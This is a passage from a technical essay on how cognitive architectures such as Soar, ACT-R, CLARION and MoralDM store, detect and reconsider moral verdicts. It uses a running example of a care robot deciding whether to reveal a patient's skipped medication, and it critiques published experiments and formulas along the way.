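Chunking assumes that the same reasoning in the same situation will give the same result. Numeric preferences break this assumption because Soar can use them to choose partly at random. Suppose the substate has two ways of predicting the patient's reaction, and picks the one that favours KEEP SILENT 60% of the time and the one that favours TELL otherwise. If Soar compiled a run that used the first, the robot would keep silent every time, although deliberation would have favoured TELL in 40% of cases. The impasse would also stop occurring, so Soar would have no more chances to learn in the substate which prediction was better.

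For this reason, Laird explains, Soar doesn't use chunking when the substate makes decisions with numeric preferences. He and his colleagues plan to allow it once the agent has enough experience that the resulting rule is very likely to be correct. Until then, an agent whose deliberation relies on such decisions has to repeat it. This takes time, but that may not be a drawback when the agent faces a serious moral choice.

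A substate can return a numeric preference if it reached the number by deterministic steps. Soar stores the result as a rule with an initial value, which reinforcement learning can adjust later. A verdict in this form is easier to correct than a fixed "better" preference. But the correction depends on a reward that reflects what went wrong, and a breach of confidence may produce no such reward. Soar also uses numeric preferences only when the other preferences don't settle the choice, so a fixed preference from an earlier deliberation would override the adjusted number.

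### Merging rules in ACT-R

ACT-R, which has no substate to summarise, uses production compilation to merge two rules that fire one after the other into a single rule that has the same effect as both. To do this, ACT-R records the last rule that fired, as Laird notes, whereas Soar records how the agent derived each fact. ACT-R therefore shortens a long deliberation one pair of steps at a time.

Suppose one rule responds to a request for secrecy by searching memory for a past case with the same drug, and the next rule repeats what the robot did in that case. If the robot told the nurse in the retrieved case, merging the two rules produces a rule that responds to a request for secrecy about this drug with TELL. The merged rule incorporates the retrieved case, so the robot no longer has to search for it.

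This rule is narrower than the one Soar learned, because it applies to only one drug. But merging also removes the retrieval step, so a failed retrieval can't trigger deliberation. A nurse's correction to the stored case wouldn't help either, because the merged rule already contains the old answer.

The merged rule doesn't take over immediately. With the usual settings it starts with a utility of 0, so it almost always loses to the first of the two original rules. Whenever the original pair fires again, ACT-R moves the merged rule's utility towards that of the first original rule, using the same learning equation as for rewards. If the original rule has a utility of 5, the learning rate is 0.2 and the noise setting s is 0.5, the merged rule progresses as follows:

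| Updates | Utility of merged rule | Chance of beating the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 3.4 | 9% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 32% |

Once the merged rule starts to fire, it receives its own rewards. These come slightly sooner because the rule skips a step, so its utility can eventually exceed the original's. This slow start protects the robot from adopting a shortcut after one unusual case. It protects less well against a bad precedent, because retrieving the same case ten times strengthens the rule as much as retrieving ten different cases.

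### Learning in both directions in CLARION

CLARION's Rule-Extraction-Refinement algorithm turns successful intuition into explicit rules, which is almost the reverse of what Soar does. Wilson and colleagues describe a test that CLARION applies after each action. If action a in state x brings reward r and leads to state y, the action counts as a success when

r + γ max Q(y, b) − Q(x, a) > threshold

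Q is the network's value for an action, b ranges over the actions available in y, and γ discounts future rewards. The test is whether the outcome was better than the network predicted by more than a set margin. When feedback is immediate, it is enough to check whether r exceeds a threshold. If the network chose a successful action and no rule covers it, CLARION adds a rule that links the state to the action.

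It then keeps two counts for each rule and for slight variations of it: PM, the number of times the action succeeded when the rule matched, and NM, the number of times it failed. To compare two conditions, A and B, for the same action, it calculates their information gain:

IG(A, B) = log₂[(PM(A) + 1) ÷ (PM(A) + NM(A) + 2)] − log₂[(PM(B) + 1) ÷ (PM(B) + NM(B) + 2)]

A positive value means that the action succeeds more often under A than under B. (The tutorial prints A's total in the second fraction as well, which looks like a slip, since the measure is supposed to compare two success rates.)

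CLARION uses this measure to revise its rules:

- **After a success**, it widens a rule that does sufficiently better than a rule matching every situation, if allowing one more value in the condition does no harm to the success rate.
- **After a failure**, it narrows a rule that doesn't do sufficiently better than the match-all rule, if removing a value improves the success rate. If this leaves some part of the condition with no permitted values, CLARION deletes the rule.

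The tutorial illustrates this with the repeating sequence 1 2 3 2 3 4. CLARION might first learn to predict 4 after 1 2 3 2 3, then widen the rule until it predicts 4 after any 2 3. The wider rule is wrong half the time, because the first 2 3 in the sequence is followed by another 2. The next number reveals the mistake, so CLARION can soon narrow the rule again.

The care robot gets much poorer feedback. Suppose it has a rule to keep silent when a patient skips drug A and asks for secrecy, and the rule has had eight successes and two failures. Its adjusted success rate is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. The match-all rule, which keeps silent in every situation, has 11 successes and 22 failures, for a rate of 12 ÷ 35 = 0.34, so the original rule's information gain over it is 1.13. The robot has also kept silent about drug B three times without incident. A rule that covers both drugs has 11 successes and two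 failures, for a rate of 12 ÷ 15 = 0.80, and its gain over the original rule is 0.09. If the gain of 1.13 passes the threshold, CLARION widens the rule to include drug B.

Unlike the Soar rule, this one takes account of the drug, but it is based on very little evidence. If missing a dose of drug B causes serious harm one time in 20, three missed doses in a row will cause no serious harm 86% of the time. The failure count also goes up by one whether the patient was annoyed or died. And CLARION multiplies both counts by 0.9 at the end of each episode, so after 20 episodes a failure counts for only 0.12. This decay is sensible in a changing game, but it gives too little weight to a rare disaster that happened many episodes ago.

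CLARION can also learn from the top down. Its network adjusts after every action, whichever level recommended it. If explicit rules repeatedly lead the robot to choose ASK and the results are good, the network assigns a higher value to ASK in similar situations and can eventually choose it without the rules. This is CLARION's closest equivalent to storing the result of deliberation. Its serious disadvantage is that the verdict is hard to change later, because deleting the explicit rule doesn't remove what the network has learned.

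### Extracting rules from a language model

In *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture*, Killian and Sun (2025) adapted the extraction algorithm to networks that process text. They put SBERT, a fairly small language model that represents sentences as lists of numbers, on CLARION's implicit level. Another network used SBERT's output to predict personality traits from 2,467 student essays.

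For each essay that the network classified correctly, they hid a few consecutive words at a time and measured how much worse the prediction became. They turned the phrases that mattered most into rules. They then deleted rules with a low success rate and, in some runs, made others more general by ignoring one word. The combined system used the rules' predictions only where the rules had done better than the network on the training essays.

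The examples that Killian and Sun report concern one trait, openness to experience:

| Set-up | Correct with network alone | Correct with rules added | Share of essays the rules covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, strongest match decides | 311 of 494 | 315 of 494 | 17% |
| Deletion, matches added up | 294 of 494 | 298 of 494 | 22% |
| Deletion and generalisation | 154 of 247 | 156 of 247 | 47% |

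These gains are too small to distinguish from chance, and they come from examples chosen because the rules helped. The experiment is better evidence that the method can produce readable rules than that it improves decisions. A rule shows which words influenced the network, but not whether they should have. For example, the method might extract a link between "don't tell the nurse" and KEEP SILENT from a care robot's network. The method also requires information about which of the network's answers were correct. The essays came with personality labels, but there is no agreed label for what the robot should have done.

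### How much time learning saves

The best figures on savings come from Soar. Newell and colleagues reran the small computer-configuration task in R1-Soar with learning switched on, then repeated it after learning.

| Selection rules supplied by hand | Decision cycles without learning | While learning | After learning | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 7 | 59 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 7 | 14 |
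| 10 | 150 | 90 | 7 | 12 |

The drop from 1,731 to 485 occurred within a single attempt, because Soar reused rules it had learned early in the task. The final figure of seven is less impressive than it looks, since it comes from repeating the identical task. Soar also needed many more rules than the programmers did to get rid of the search, because the rules it learned were more specific.

A test of 15 typical orders on the larger version better reflects ordinary use. The published figures add up to 1,583 decision cycles before learning, 1,361 during the first learning pass, 812 when Soar repeated the orders, and 261 after a second round of learning. Meanwhile, the number of rules grew from 314 to 444. Newell and colleagues attribute the improvement in the first pass mainly to reuse within each order. Transfer between orders was small and sometimes harmful, because over-general rules sent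 the search in the wrong direction and Soar took time to recover.

The eight puzzle shows the same difference between repetition and transfer. Soar examined 20 states to solve one puzzle without learning, 15 while learning, and 10 when it solved the same puzzle again. When it had practised only on a different puzzle, it examined 16. A care robot rarely meets exactly the same case twice, so its savings would probably be closer to those Soar made after practising on a different puzzle.

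Learning removed the look-ahead in the eight puzzle, which made solutions faster but not necessarily better. The scoring rule still determined the path, and Newell and colleagues point out that the learned rules contained its imperfections.

### Rules that cost more than they save

Decision cycles don't measure the time spent matching rules within each cycle. A learned rule can replace a long search and still slow the agent down, because Soar has to find every combination of facts that fits the rule's conditions. Suppose the care robot learns a rule with a chain of four conditions about drug interactions, and each drug in the chain is linked to ten others. Soar could have 10,000 combinations to check, even when the rule is irrelevant to the current choice.

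Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom studied this problem under the name "expensive chunks". Their remedy was to allow each attribute of an object only one value. This prevents the combinations from multiplying, but it makes sets, such as a patient's list of drugs, awkward to represent.

Newell and colleagues had already met one form of the problem. When a substate copied several parts of a state, the learned rule could match once for every ordering of those parts, so seven similar parts would give 5,040 matches. Newell and colleagues split such rules into simpler ones and had Soar reorder the conditions to make matching faster. Laird reports that in tests of the current method, the overhead of analysing the reasoning was minimal and the improvement in performance was much greater. A builder should still measure the robot's response time as its rules accumulate, especially if it has to react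 in emergencies.

### What a designer can do

The simplest precaution is to limit which verdicts the agent stores. The care robot could learn how to find the nurse or look up a drug but deliberate afresh about whether to break a confidence. It would keep most of the time saved on routine work but be slower in every moral case. The restriction has to depend on what the verdict is about, because one based on the level of the substate only postpones storing a moral verdict. The 1987 version of Soar had a setting of this second kind, which built rules only for substates that had no further substates below them. Once Soar has learned the lowest level, the level above no longer needs substates and becomes eligible in turn. With enough practice, the setting produces the same rules as unrestricted learning.

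Keeping the trace of each deliberation lets a reviewer check why a rule exists. Soar has commands for tracing its learning and explaining a learned rule, and a reviewer who saw the conditions of the KEEP SILENT rule might notice that none of them concerned risk. But this review takes time. R1-Soar learned 130 rules from 15 orders, and a robot that worked for months could learn far more than anyone would read. A trace also shows what the reasoning used more clearly than what it missed, so the reviewer needs a separate list of facts that ought to matter, such as the drug's risk and whether the patient understands it.

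A designer could also require several deliberations to reach the same verdict before the agent stores it. ACT-R's slow adoption of merged rules has a similar effect. Repetition filters out verdicts that depended on chance or on a passing feature of one case, but the robot has to keep deliberating for longer before it gets faster. Repetition doesn't help if every deliberation leaves out the same consideration. Ten cases that all involve low-risk drugs will all lead to KEEP SILENT whether or not the robot considers risk, so the cases should differ in the features that might change the answer.

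Finally, the designer needs a way to make the robot reconsider a stored rule. In Soar, one way to do this is to include a version number for the robot's guidance in the superstate and have the reasoning test it before returning a verdict. Soar then traces back through the reasoning and makes the version number a condition of the learned rule. When clinicians revise the guidance, the designer changes the number, the rules learned under the old version stop matching, and the impasses return. The robot then has to deliberate again about every case those rules covered, including those where the old verdict was still right.

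A more selective method is to write a rule that makes TELL better than KEEP SILENT whenever the drug is dangerous to miss. If those are the only two options, this rule contradicts the stored one, and Soar reaches a conflict impasse. This method preserves the stored verdict for ordinary drugs, but the designer has to know in advance which feature should trigger new deliberation. It can also fail if ASK is available, since Soar may then select ASK by default.

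## Writing a moral choice so that a conflict can be detected

For a robot to reconsider a stored verdict when a drug is dangerous, its rules must be able to test for the danger. The first deliberation depends on this too, because a trigger responds to patterns among preferences, utilities or drives, and a moral consideration can't set it off until a programmer or a learned component has put it into one of those forms. Two programmers could agree completely about what a care robot owes its patients but write the same duties in different ways, and as a result only one of their robots would stop to deliberate.

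Some conflicts disappear even earlier, when the agent classifies the situation. According to *Moral conflict and moral reasoning*, someone who fits a case to the wrong prototype also forms the wrong expectations about what will happen and how to respond. If the care robot classifies "please don't tell the nurse" as a complaint about the nurse, its rule about confidences won't match, no matter how the programmer wrote it.

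### Four ways to write a duty

The strictest way to write a duty is as an absolute requirement or prohibition. In Soar, if one rule requires TELL to protect the patient's health and another prohibits it to keep the patient's confidence, the result is a constraint failure. But the programmer could also write the health duty as a ban on KEEP SILENT, which sounds equivalent to requiring TELL. No rule then requires anything, and Soar's prohibit filter removes both TELL and KEEP SILENT. If ASK is the third option, it is the only candidate left, so Soar selects it without an impasse and the conflict goes undetected.

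Absolute duties also have no degrees, so the robot reaches the same constraint failure over a missed vitamin as over a missed heart drug, unless the programmer wrote the difference into the rules' conditions. A robot with many such duties would constantly interrupt its work, and the staff would probably start to ignore it.

A programmer can rank the duties, for example by putting health above confidentiality whenever they clash. This hides the conflict, because the programmer has resolved it in advance for every patient and every drug. Alternatively, the programmer can write rules for each duty that rank the options, and Soar can check whether the rankings agree. Suppose the health rules put TELL first, ASK second and KEEP SILENT third, and the confidentiality rules give the opposite order. Each option is then worse than another on at least one list, so Soar removes all three and signals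 a conflict.

If every duty ranks every option, with no ties and no other preferences, Soar reaches a conflict impasse exactly when the duties disagree about the best option. This is because an option survives the better/worse filter only if no duty places another option above it, so a survivor must be first on every list. Complete rankings also prevent ASK from winning simply because no rule compares it with anything. They require more work from the programmer, since each duty needs n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n options, or 45 for ten options. The robot will also stop over small disagreements, because a ranking doesn't record how much better one option is than another.

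Weights do record this. Suppose that each duty adds points to TELL or subtracts them, and that KEEP SILENT counts as zero.

| Case | Health | Confidence | Total for TELL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient skips a vitamin and doesn't mind who knows | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| A patient skips a heart drug and asks for secrecy | +9 | −8 | 1 |

The second case contains a serious conflict and the first contains none, but the totals are equal. A trigger that fires when the leading option is only slightly ahead would treat them alike. To tell them apart, the builder has to keep the reasons for and against TELL separate until the trigger has read them. A simple measure would be

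conflict = the smaller of (total points for, total points against)

This gives 0 for the vitamin and 8 for the heart drug. It is crude, and somebody has to assign the points, but it responds to the feature that matters.

Weights also allow enough small considerations to override any duty, so they are poorly suited to ruling out acts that should never happen. They can produce odd behaviour even when the agent detects nothing wrong. According to Robohub, Isaac Asimov's early robot stories treat his Three Laws as forces of varying strength, which can balance in ways nobody intended. In "Runaround", a robot circles a dangerous pool because its order to approach is exactly as strong as its tendency to protect itself. It neither completes the errand nor reports a problem.

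CLARION's drives act at an earlier stage, because they help to select the goal that the agent brings to the choice. In the earlier example, protecting the patient's health scored 0.84 and keeping the patient's trust scored 0.78, when the robot's drive to belong had a strength of 0.6. Suppose that after a morning of friendly conversation, the robot's deficit in belonging falls from 0.8 to 0.2. With the same gain and baseline, the drive's strength is now 0.50 × 0.2 + 0.20 = 0.3, and the scores become:

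- Health: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78
- Trust: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.51

The patient, the drug and the request haven't changed, but a near tie between the goals has become a clear win for health. A monitor that checks for close scores would have flagged a conflict before the conversations but not after them. People's sense of conflict may well vary in this way, which makes drives useful in a model of people. But a robot's duties to its patients shouldn't depend on how much conversation it has had that morning.

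The care robot probably needs a mixture of these forms. It could use prohibitions for the few acts it should never perform and complete rankings to detect disagreement about everything else. In the substate, it could then use separately recorded weights to judge whether a disagreement is serious, so that it settles trivial conflicts quickly and deliberates longer about serious ones.

### CLARION's two models of moral judgment

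Much of the psychology behind moral models comes from trolley problems, in which an agent can save several people from a runaway trolley by causing another person's death. Researchers call an answer utilitarian if it accepts the death because more people survive, and deontological if it rejects the act as wrong in itself. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene defends the theory that automatic emotional responses drive typical deontological judgments and controlled reasoning drives typical utilitarian ones.

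Sun has used CLARION to compare this kind of theory with one based on motivation. The human data show how moral judgment is affected by whether the agent uses physical force on the victim, whether the agent intends the harm, and whether the person judging has to do another task at the same time. Hajdas (2025) summarises Bretz and Sun's later version of the comparison in *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* Both models rated how permissible an action was and produced simulated response times, which Bretz and Sun compared with people's. One pair of cases contrasts pushing a person onto the tracks with pressing a button that drops the person there.

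The first model assumes a conflict between fast emotional judgments and slower, reasoned calculation. In the second, without that division, implicit and explicit processes interact, and the agent's motives influence the result. The first model reproduced part of the human pattern but failed on impersonal dilemmas, in which the agent causes harm less directly. The second reproduced all the main features of the data.

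That is a point in favour of the motivational model, though Hajdas reports no measure of how close either fit was. Bretz and Sun built both models and derived the motivational theory from CLARION, so a supporter of the emotion-reason theory might have built a stronger model of it. Drives probably also give the modellers more to adjust, which makes a good fit easier to achieve.

The less accurate model, which treats emotional and reasoned judgment as separate processes, may be more useful for triggering deliberation, because a monitor can compare the two answers and start deliberation when they differ. If motives shape both judgments from the beginning, the two may agree on TELL because the same drive pushed both towards it. This problem is more serious than the one with CLARION's combination of levels, where the disagreement exists before CLARION adds the values together. As Hajdas describes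 them, neither model starts a further round of reasoning when a conflict is detected.

The human evidence on mental load also only partly supports the emotion-reason theory. Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2007), in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, tested the theory by giving people a second task while they judged moral dilemmas. According to Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, people who also had to watch for the number 5 took longer to approve of acts such as smothering a baby, but no longer to approve of refraining. The second task therefore seems to use some of the same mental resources as utilitarian judgment. However, people approved of the smothering just as often, when they should have approved less often if emotion and reasoning simply competed. Greene and colleagues suggest that the participants were determined to push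 through the distraction, an explanation that Scientific American finds doubtful.

*Dual processes and moral conflict* reports three studies that are more directly relevant to triggers. People performed a demanding task while judging two kinds of dilemma. In one kind, utilitarian and deontological considerations favoured different answers, and in the other, the same answer. Even people who gave deontological answers were less confident about the conflicting dilemmas and found them harder, and the demanding task did not reduce these effects. The paper concludes that intuition supplies both kinds of consideration.

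If that is right, people notice a moral conflict quickly because both considerations are already present, and slow reasoning can come afterwards. A machine could likewise run a lightweight check for opposing duties before every action. But the check would work only if the machine represented both duties from the start, because a robot whose ready response contains only the health duty has nothing to compare it with.

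### How MoralDM chooses between rules and consequences

MoralDM is a program that reproduces people's answers to moral dilemmas, including answers that lead to a worse total outcome. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, describe how they built and ran it. The program looks for sacred values, which are values that people refuse to trade against anything else, whatever the consequences. It then chooses among three methods:

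- If the case involves no sacred value, it picks the option with the highest utility.
- If the case involves a sacred value and the options' utilities are of similar size, it picks the option that doesn't violate the value.
- If the case involves a sacred value and the utilities differ greatly, it again picks the highest utility.

A sacred value in MoralDM is therefore an absolute duty with an exception for very large stakes. To decide whether two utilities, a and b, are close, the program uses the test

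|a − b| ≤ k × the larger of |a| and |b|

where k lies between 0 and 1. A higher k makes the program less sensitive to quantities, and a sacred value raises k.

Their main example concerns a convoy of food trucks during a famine. Diverting it to a second refugee camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. MoralDM gives the diversion a utility of 900 and inaction a utility of −900. Dehghani and colleagues say that the sacred value of life raises k from 0 to 1, which makes the two utilities close, so the program does not divert the convoy. Most participants in the original experiment also preferred not to divert it.

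The printed formulas don't give this result. The two utilities are 1,800 apart, and even with k at 1, the test allows a difference of only 900. The printed formula for raising k also gives an increase of 0 in this case instead of 1. The program that Dehghani and colleagues ran must have differed from the description. Anyone who rebuilt MoralDM from the printed formulas would get a system that treats the utilities as far apart and diverts the convoy. A moral choice can therefore depend heavily on a technical definition of "close" that nobody would think of as a moral principle.

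MoralDM has a second way to reach an answer. While the rules work on a case, another module searches the cases that the program has already solved for one with a similar structure. For the convoy, it finds a case about road safety, in which the program's answer was not to move money from an area where it saved 50 lives to one where it would save 200. If only one module produces an answer, MoralDM uses it. If their answers differ, MoralDM uses the one from the rules.

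This disagreement would make a good trigger because the explicit principles and the precedents support different choices. MoralDM detects it but does no further reasoning. Only the failure of both modules resembles an impasse, and the program then gives no decision.

It also favours inaction when a sacred value is involved. In the convoy case, letting 1,000 people die by doing nothing doesn't count as violating the value of life. By the same logic, the care robot could treat both health and confidentiality as sacred and still find no conflict. TELL would break a confidence, while KEEP SILENT would only allow harm, so the robot would keep silent.

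Dehghani and colleagues tested MoralDM on dilemmas from published psychology experiments. In the first test, it matched the participants' usual answer in all eight cases, but so would a program that always chose the option with the lower total utility, because that was the usual answer in every case. In the second test, MoralDM matched 11 of 12 cases.

| Part of MoralDM | Matches in the 12-case test |
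|---|---|
| Rules alone | 8 |
| Comparison with past cases alone | 11 |
| Both together | 11 |

The rules produced no answer in the other four cases. In one, about Israeli settlements, the program had no rule identifying Israeli land as a sacred value for Israelis. The comparison module still found an answer by matching the case to others, including one about a nature preserve. It was fortunate that the rules produced nothing, because if they had classified the case as one without sacred values, MoralDM would have calculated the utilities and returned an answer with no sign of a problem.

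Dehghani and colleagues knew that the way a researcher writes a case can determine the result, a danger they call tailorability. To reduce it, they had a language program translate simplified English versions of the dilemmas into logic, with some human help. But the program couldn't translate eight of the 12 cases in the second test, so the researchers encoded those by hand. The 11 matches are therefore partly evidence about the researchers' own encoding.

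A third experiment varied the number of solved cases in memory from one to seven. With more cases, the comparison module failed to answer much less often, and mostly gave correct answers instead. The share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but the change was not statistically significant. A trigger that relied on missing answers would therefore have fired less and less often while the errors continued.

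MoralDM's choice between rules and consequences is fixed in advance. *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture* instead models this choice as one people learn by adjusting how much they rely on moral rules and on cost-benefit reasoning. As with ACT-R's utilities, the quality of the learned balance depends on the quality of the feedback.

### ICARUS, LIDA, Soar and ACT-R

Wayne Iba and Pat Langley took a different approach. They implemented their view of moral cognition in ICARUS, another cognitive architecture, and concluded that morality is a special case of everyday cognition. Wendell Wallach, Stan Franklin and Colin Allen reached a similar position with LIDA, an architecture based on theories of consciousness and attention. Their *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* proposes that the same mechanisms make moral and other decisions. It describes a design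 but reports no working moral agent, and it states that no existing computer system could make sophisticated moral decisions.

If an architecture handles moral choices with the same mechanisms as other choices, the same conditions trigger deliberation, and nothing in the architecture marks a choice as moral. A builder therefore doesn't need to define morality before the agent can deliberate about it. The disadvantage is that the agent won't deliberate about a grave choice if it wouldn't deliberate about an equally clear-cut trivial one. Someone still has to write the duties so that conflicts between them produce whatever the architecture treats as a difficulty.

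Researchers have built and run several small moral agents on cognitive architectures. The table lists five of the nine systems that Hajdas reviews. DIARC is an architecture for robots, and ARCADIA is an architecture centered on attention.

| System | Moral choice | What guides the choice | How the researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soar home robot | Whether to obey, partly obey or refuse a request for food | Utility scores | Whether it chose the highest score |
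| ACT-R storyteller | Whether to keep urging someone to wear a mask | Virtue ethics and prepared dialogue | 64 people rated its ethics, persuasiveness and how engaging it was |
| LIDA care agent | Whether to finish feeding a patient when a call comes | Simple constraints | No formal evaluation |
| DIARC robot | Whether to photograph people in a washroom | Rules that depend on the place | Whether it refused |
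| ARCADIA agent | Whether to resist picking up a forbidden key | Self-control | Whether it brought back the permitted key |

The Soar robot is the most relevant to impasses, but it makes its moral choice by picking the action with the highest score. One action nearly always scores highest, so Soar will rarely reach an impasse over the request itself. If the robot partly obeys by suggesting a healthier food, it does so because that option scored best, and it may never detect that the person's wishes conflicted with their health.

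Related Soar projects also focus on what the robot does with a command. *Application of modified Asimov's laws to the agent of home service robot* (Van Dang, Jun and colleagues, 2018) adapts Asimov's laws for an agent that delivers food to elderly and sick people. *Implementation of a Refusable Human-Robot Interaction Task with Humanoid Robot* (Dang, Tran and colleagues) describes a humanoid robot, connected to Soar, that recognises spoken commands and can refuse them. A single prohibition is enough to produce a refusal, so a refusal shows that a constraint worked but not that the robot noticed a conflict between two duties.

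ARCADIA's agent detects a conflict between actions, but its programmers specified that conflict by hand. Specifying conflicts this way may be acceptable for two coloured keys. A care robot would need to derive them from the facts of the case, since nobody can list every pair of actions that might conflict on a hospital ward.

None of the nine systems in Hajdas's review is a Soar or ACT-R model that researchers fitted to human moral verdicts. People did rate how ethical the ACT-R storyteller seemed, but those ratings do not show whether it judges cases as people do. No architecture appears twice in the review, and the systems have no test in common, so we cannot tell from this work whether Soar's impasses detect moral conflict better than ACT-R's rules or CLARION's drives.

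### Why a match with human verdicts doesn't make a verdict right

Dehghani and colleagues count MoralDM's answer as correct if it matches the participants' answer. In the famine case, the "correct" choice is to let 1,000 people die to avoid causing the deaths of 100. Some moral philosophers would defend that choice and others would reject it, and MoralDM's fit to the data supports neither side. The same objection applies to the CLARION models. To match people, a model has to judge causing a death by a push more harshly than causing the same death by a button, though it is hard to see why using a button should be more acceptable.

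The modellers reply that they are explaining moral judgment, not making recommendations about it. According to Hajdas, researchers who model people will often accept morally poor answers if people give them too, while researchers who build moral agents aim for behaviour that is ideal by some ethical standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* similarly separates the question of how people make moral judgments from the question of what philosophers should do with that knowledge.

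This is a fair defence of the models as psychology. It doesn't help a builder who puts a fitted model in a care robot, because the robot will act on those judgments and its actions will affect patients. The builder would need a separate argument that people judge this kind of case well. That argument looks difficult to make for trolley problems, where people judge pushing someone differently from pressing a button.

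Human data could still be useful for deciding when the robot should deliberate. People may hesitate over a case for good reasons even if their verdict is wrong, so a model that predicts hesitation could identify cases that need more thought. Such a model should fit people's confidence and the difficulty they report, as well as their verdicts. The CLARION models come closest because they produce response times. However, people can also be slow for reasons unrelated to moral conflict, such as a long or confusing story.

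## Triggering deliberation when a learned model scores the options

Most of the moral agents described so far use principles, drives or cases that somebody wrote down. Someone building a care robot now might avoid much of that writing by having a learned model, such as a neural network or a language model, score each option. ACT-R and CLARION already choose by numbers, so the scores fit in easily, and both architectures have the same difficulty with near ties as before. Soar changes more, because the obvious way to enter the scores turns off the tie impasse.

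### What numeric preferences do to an impasse

Soar accepts scores as numeric preferences. According to the Soar manual, a numeric preference includes an indifferent preference. If all the remaining options have scores, they pass the final indifference test, and Soar picks one without an impasse, however close the scores are.

The pick depends on a policy that the builder sets. Suppose the policy is a softmax, the formula that CLARION uses to pick an action, and only TELL and KEEP SILENT are available. The robot then chooses TELL with these probabilities:

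| Score for TELL | Score for KEEP SILENT | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 | Highest score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 50.5% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 69% | 99.97% | 100% |

With scores of 0.51 and 0.49 and a temperature of 1, the robot chooses almost at random. At that temperature, it also keeps the secret 31% of the time when telling scores 0.80 higher. A care robot should probably always choose the highest-scoring option. Its choices would then be consistent, but it would treat a lead of 0.02 the same as a lead of 0.80, and it would no more deliberate over a close decision than it does when it chooses at random.

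The tie returns if one option has no score. If the model scores TELL and KEEP SILENT but not ASK, and no rule makes ASK indifferent to the others, Soar passes all three to a substate. A programmer might prevent this by marking ASK as indifferent, but according to the manual, a numeric preference that competes with a plain indifferent one is treated as plain indifferent too. Soar might then ignore a score of 0.95 for TELL.

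When several models score the same option, Soar averages or adds the scores, depending on a setting. Suppose a model trained on health outcomes gives TELL 0.9 and KEEP SILENT 0.1, and a model trained on privacy gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both options average 0.5, the same result as if both models had scored each option 0.5. Adding has the further drawback of favouring options that more models have scored. If both models give TELL 0.4 and only one scores ASK, at 0.6, TELL wins by 0.8 to 0.6 when the scores are added, but ASK wins by 0.6 to 0.4 when they are averaged.

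One large benefit of Soar is that it applies symbolic preferences before numeric scores. A rule that prohibits KEEP SILENT when a drug is dangerous to miss therefore removes that option even if the model scores it at 0.99. Conflicting rules also still cause a conflict impasse, whatever the scores. A builder can therefore write the most important duties as symbolic preferences and use the learned scores only to choose among the options those duties allow. But this protection depends on the rule's conditions. If another learned model wrongly classifies the drug as safe to miss, the prohibition doesn't apply.

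### Four ways to restore a trigger

The builder can restore impasses by recording the scores as facts in working memory instead of entering them as numeric preferences. Rules can then test the scores and create preferences based on the results. The table compares four ways of doing this.

| Method | Impasse it produces in Soar | What it detects | What it needs | Weakness if one model supplies both options and check |
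|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank options only when scores differ by a margin | Tie | Near ties in the model's scores | Scores that reflect real uncertainty | A confident mistake has a wide margin |
| Compare the model's ranking with explicit rules | Conflict | Disagreement between the model and the rules | Rules that cover the case | Rules written by the model repeat its errors |
| Let the model decline | Tie or state no-change | Cases the model recognises as beyond it | A reliable way to abstain | The model doesn't know what it has missed |
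| Check the chosen action before carrying it out | Operator no-change | Objections that the selection overlooked | Time, and separate information about the case | The check accepts the model's own description |

A rule marks one option as better than another only if that option's score is higher by more than a margin m. If m is 0.2 and the scores are 0.8 for TELL, 0.4 for ASK and 0.2 for KEEP SILENT, the rule marks TELL as better than both alternatives, and Soar selects it. If two options score 0.51 and 0.49, the rule ranks neither above the other, so Soar signals a tie.

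If the rules create no other preferences, the options that survive are exactly those within m of the highest score, because any option further below is worse than the top option and drops out. Soar therefore acts immediately when the top option leads every other by more than m, and deliberates otherwise. This method can't produce a conflict, since preferences derived from a single list of scores can't contradict each other.

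The margin means little unless the scores are calibrated, so that options the model gives an 80% chance of being right turn out to be right about 80% of the time. Suppose a network's raw outputs for TELL and KEEP SILENT differ by 1. If the builder converts them into probabilities with a softmax, the gap is 0.46 at temperature 1 and 0.10 at temperature 5. With m at 0.2, the robot acts at the first temperature and deliberates at the second, although the network hasn't changed.

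If the scores are calibrated, the builder can also make the threshold depend on the stakes. Let p be the chance that the model's first choice is acceptable, d the chance that the choice after deliberation is, L the cost of a bad choice and c the cost of the delay. Deliberation is worthwhile when

(d − p) × L > c

With d at 0.95 and c at 5, the system should deliberate about a heart drug with L at 100 whenever p is below 0.90, but about pillows with L at 10 only when p is below 0.45. ACT-R's older equation makes the same trade-off, but uses a rule's average record instead of the model's confidence in the present case. The builder still has to supply L, and people must agree about which past choices were acceptable to calibrate the model.

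A builder can compare the learned model with explicit rules by having each rank all the options. If they disagree about the best one, Soar signals a conflict, as it does when two duties with complete rankings disagree. Combining this method with a margin can hide the model's uncertainty. If the model's scores are all close, it contributes no ranking, and a rule that favours KEEP SILENT settles the choice without an impasse.

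The comparison catches fewer errors when the rules and the model tend to make the same ones. Suppose there are two options, and the model and the rules each pick the wrong one 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 18% of cases and are both wrong in only 1%. If they make the same errors, they never disagree, and the robot acts wrongly without deliberating in 10% of cases. Having a language model write the rules that will check it makes shared errors more likely.

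When a model declines, the result depends on what it leaves out. If neither the model nor any rule proposes an option, Soar reaches a state no-change impasse. If rules propose the options and the model creates no preferences among them, Soar reaches a tie impasse. But if the model proposes only TELL and no rule proposes anything else, Soar selects TELL. A builder should therefore have rules propose a fixed set of options, including ASK and calling a human, so that the model can't remove an option by failing to propose it.

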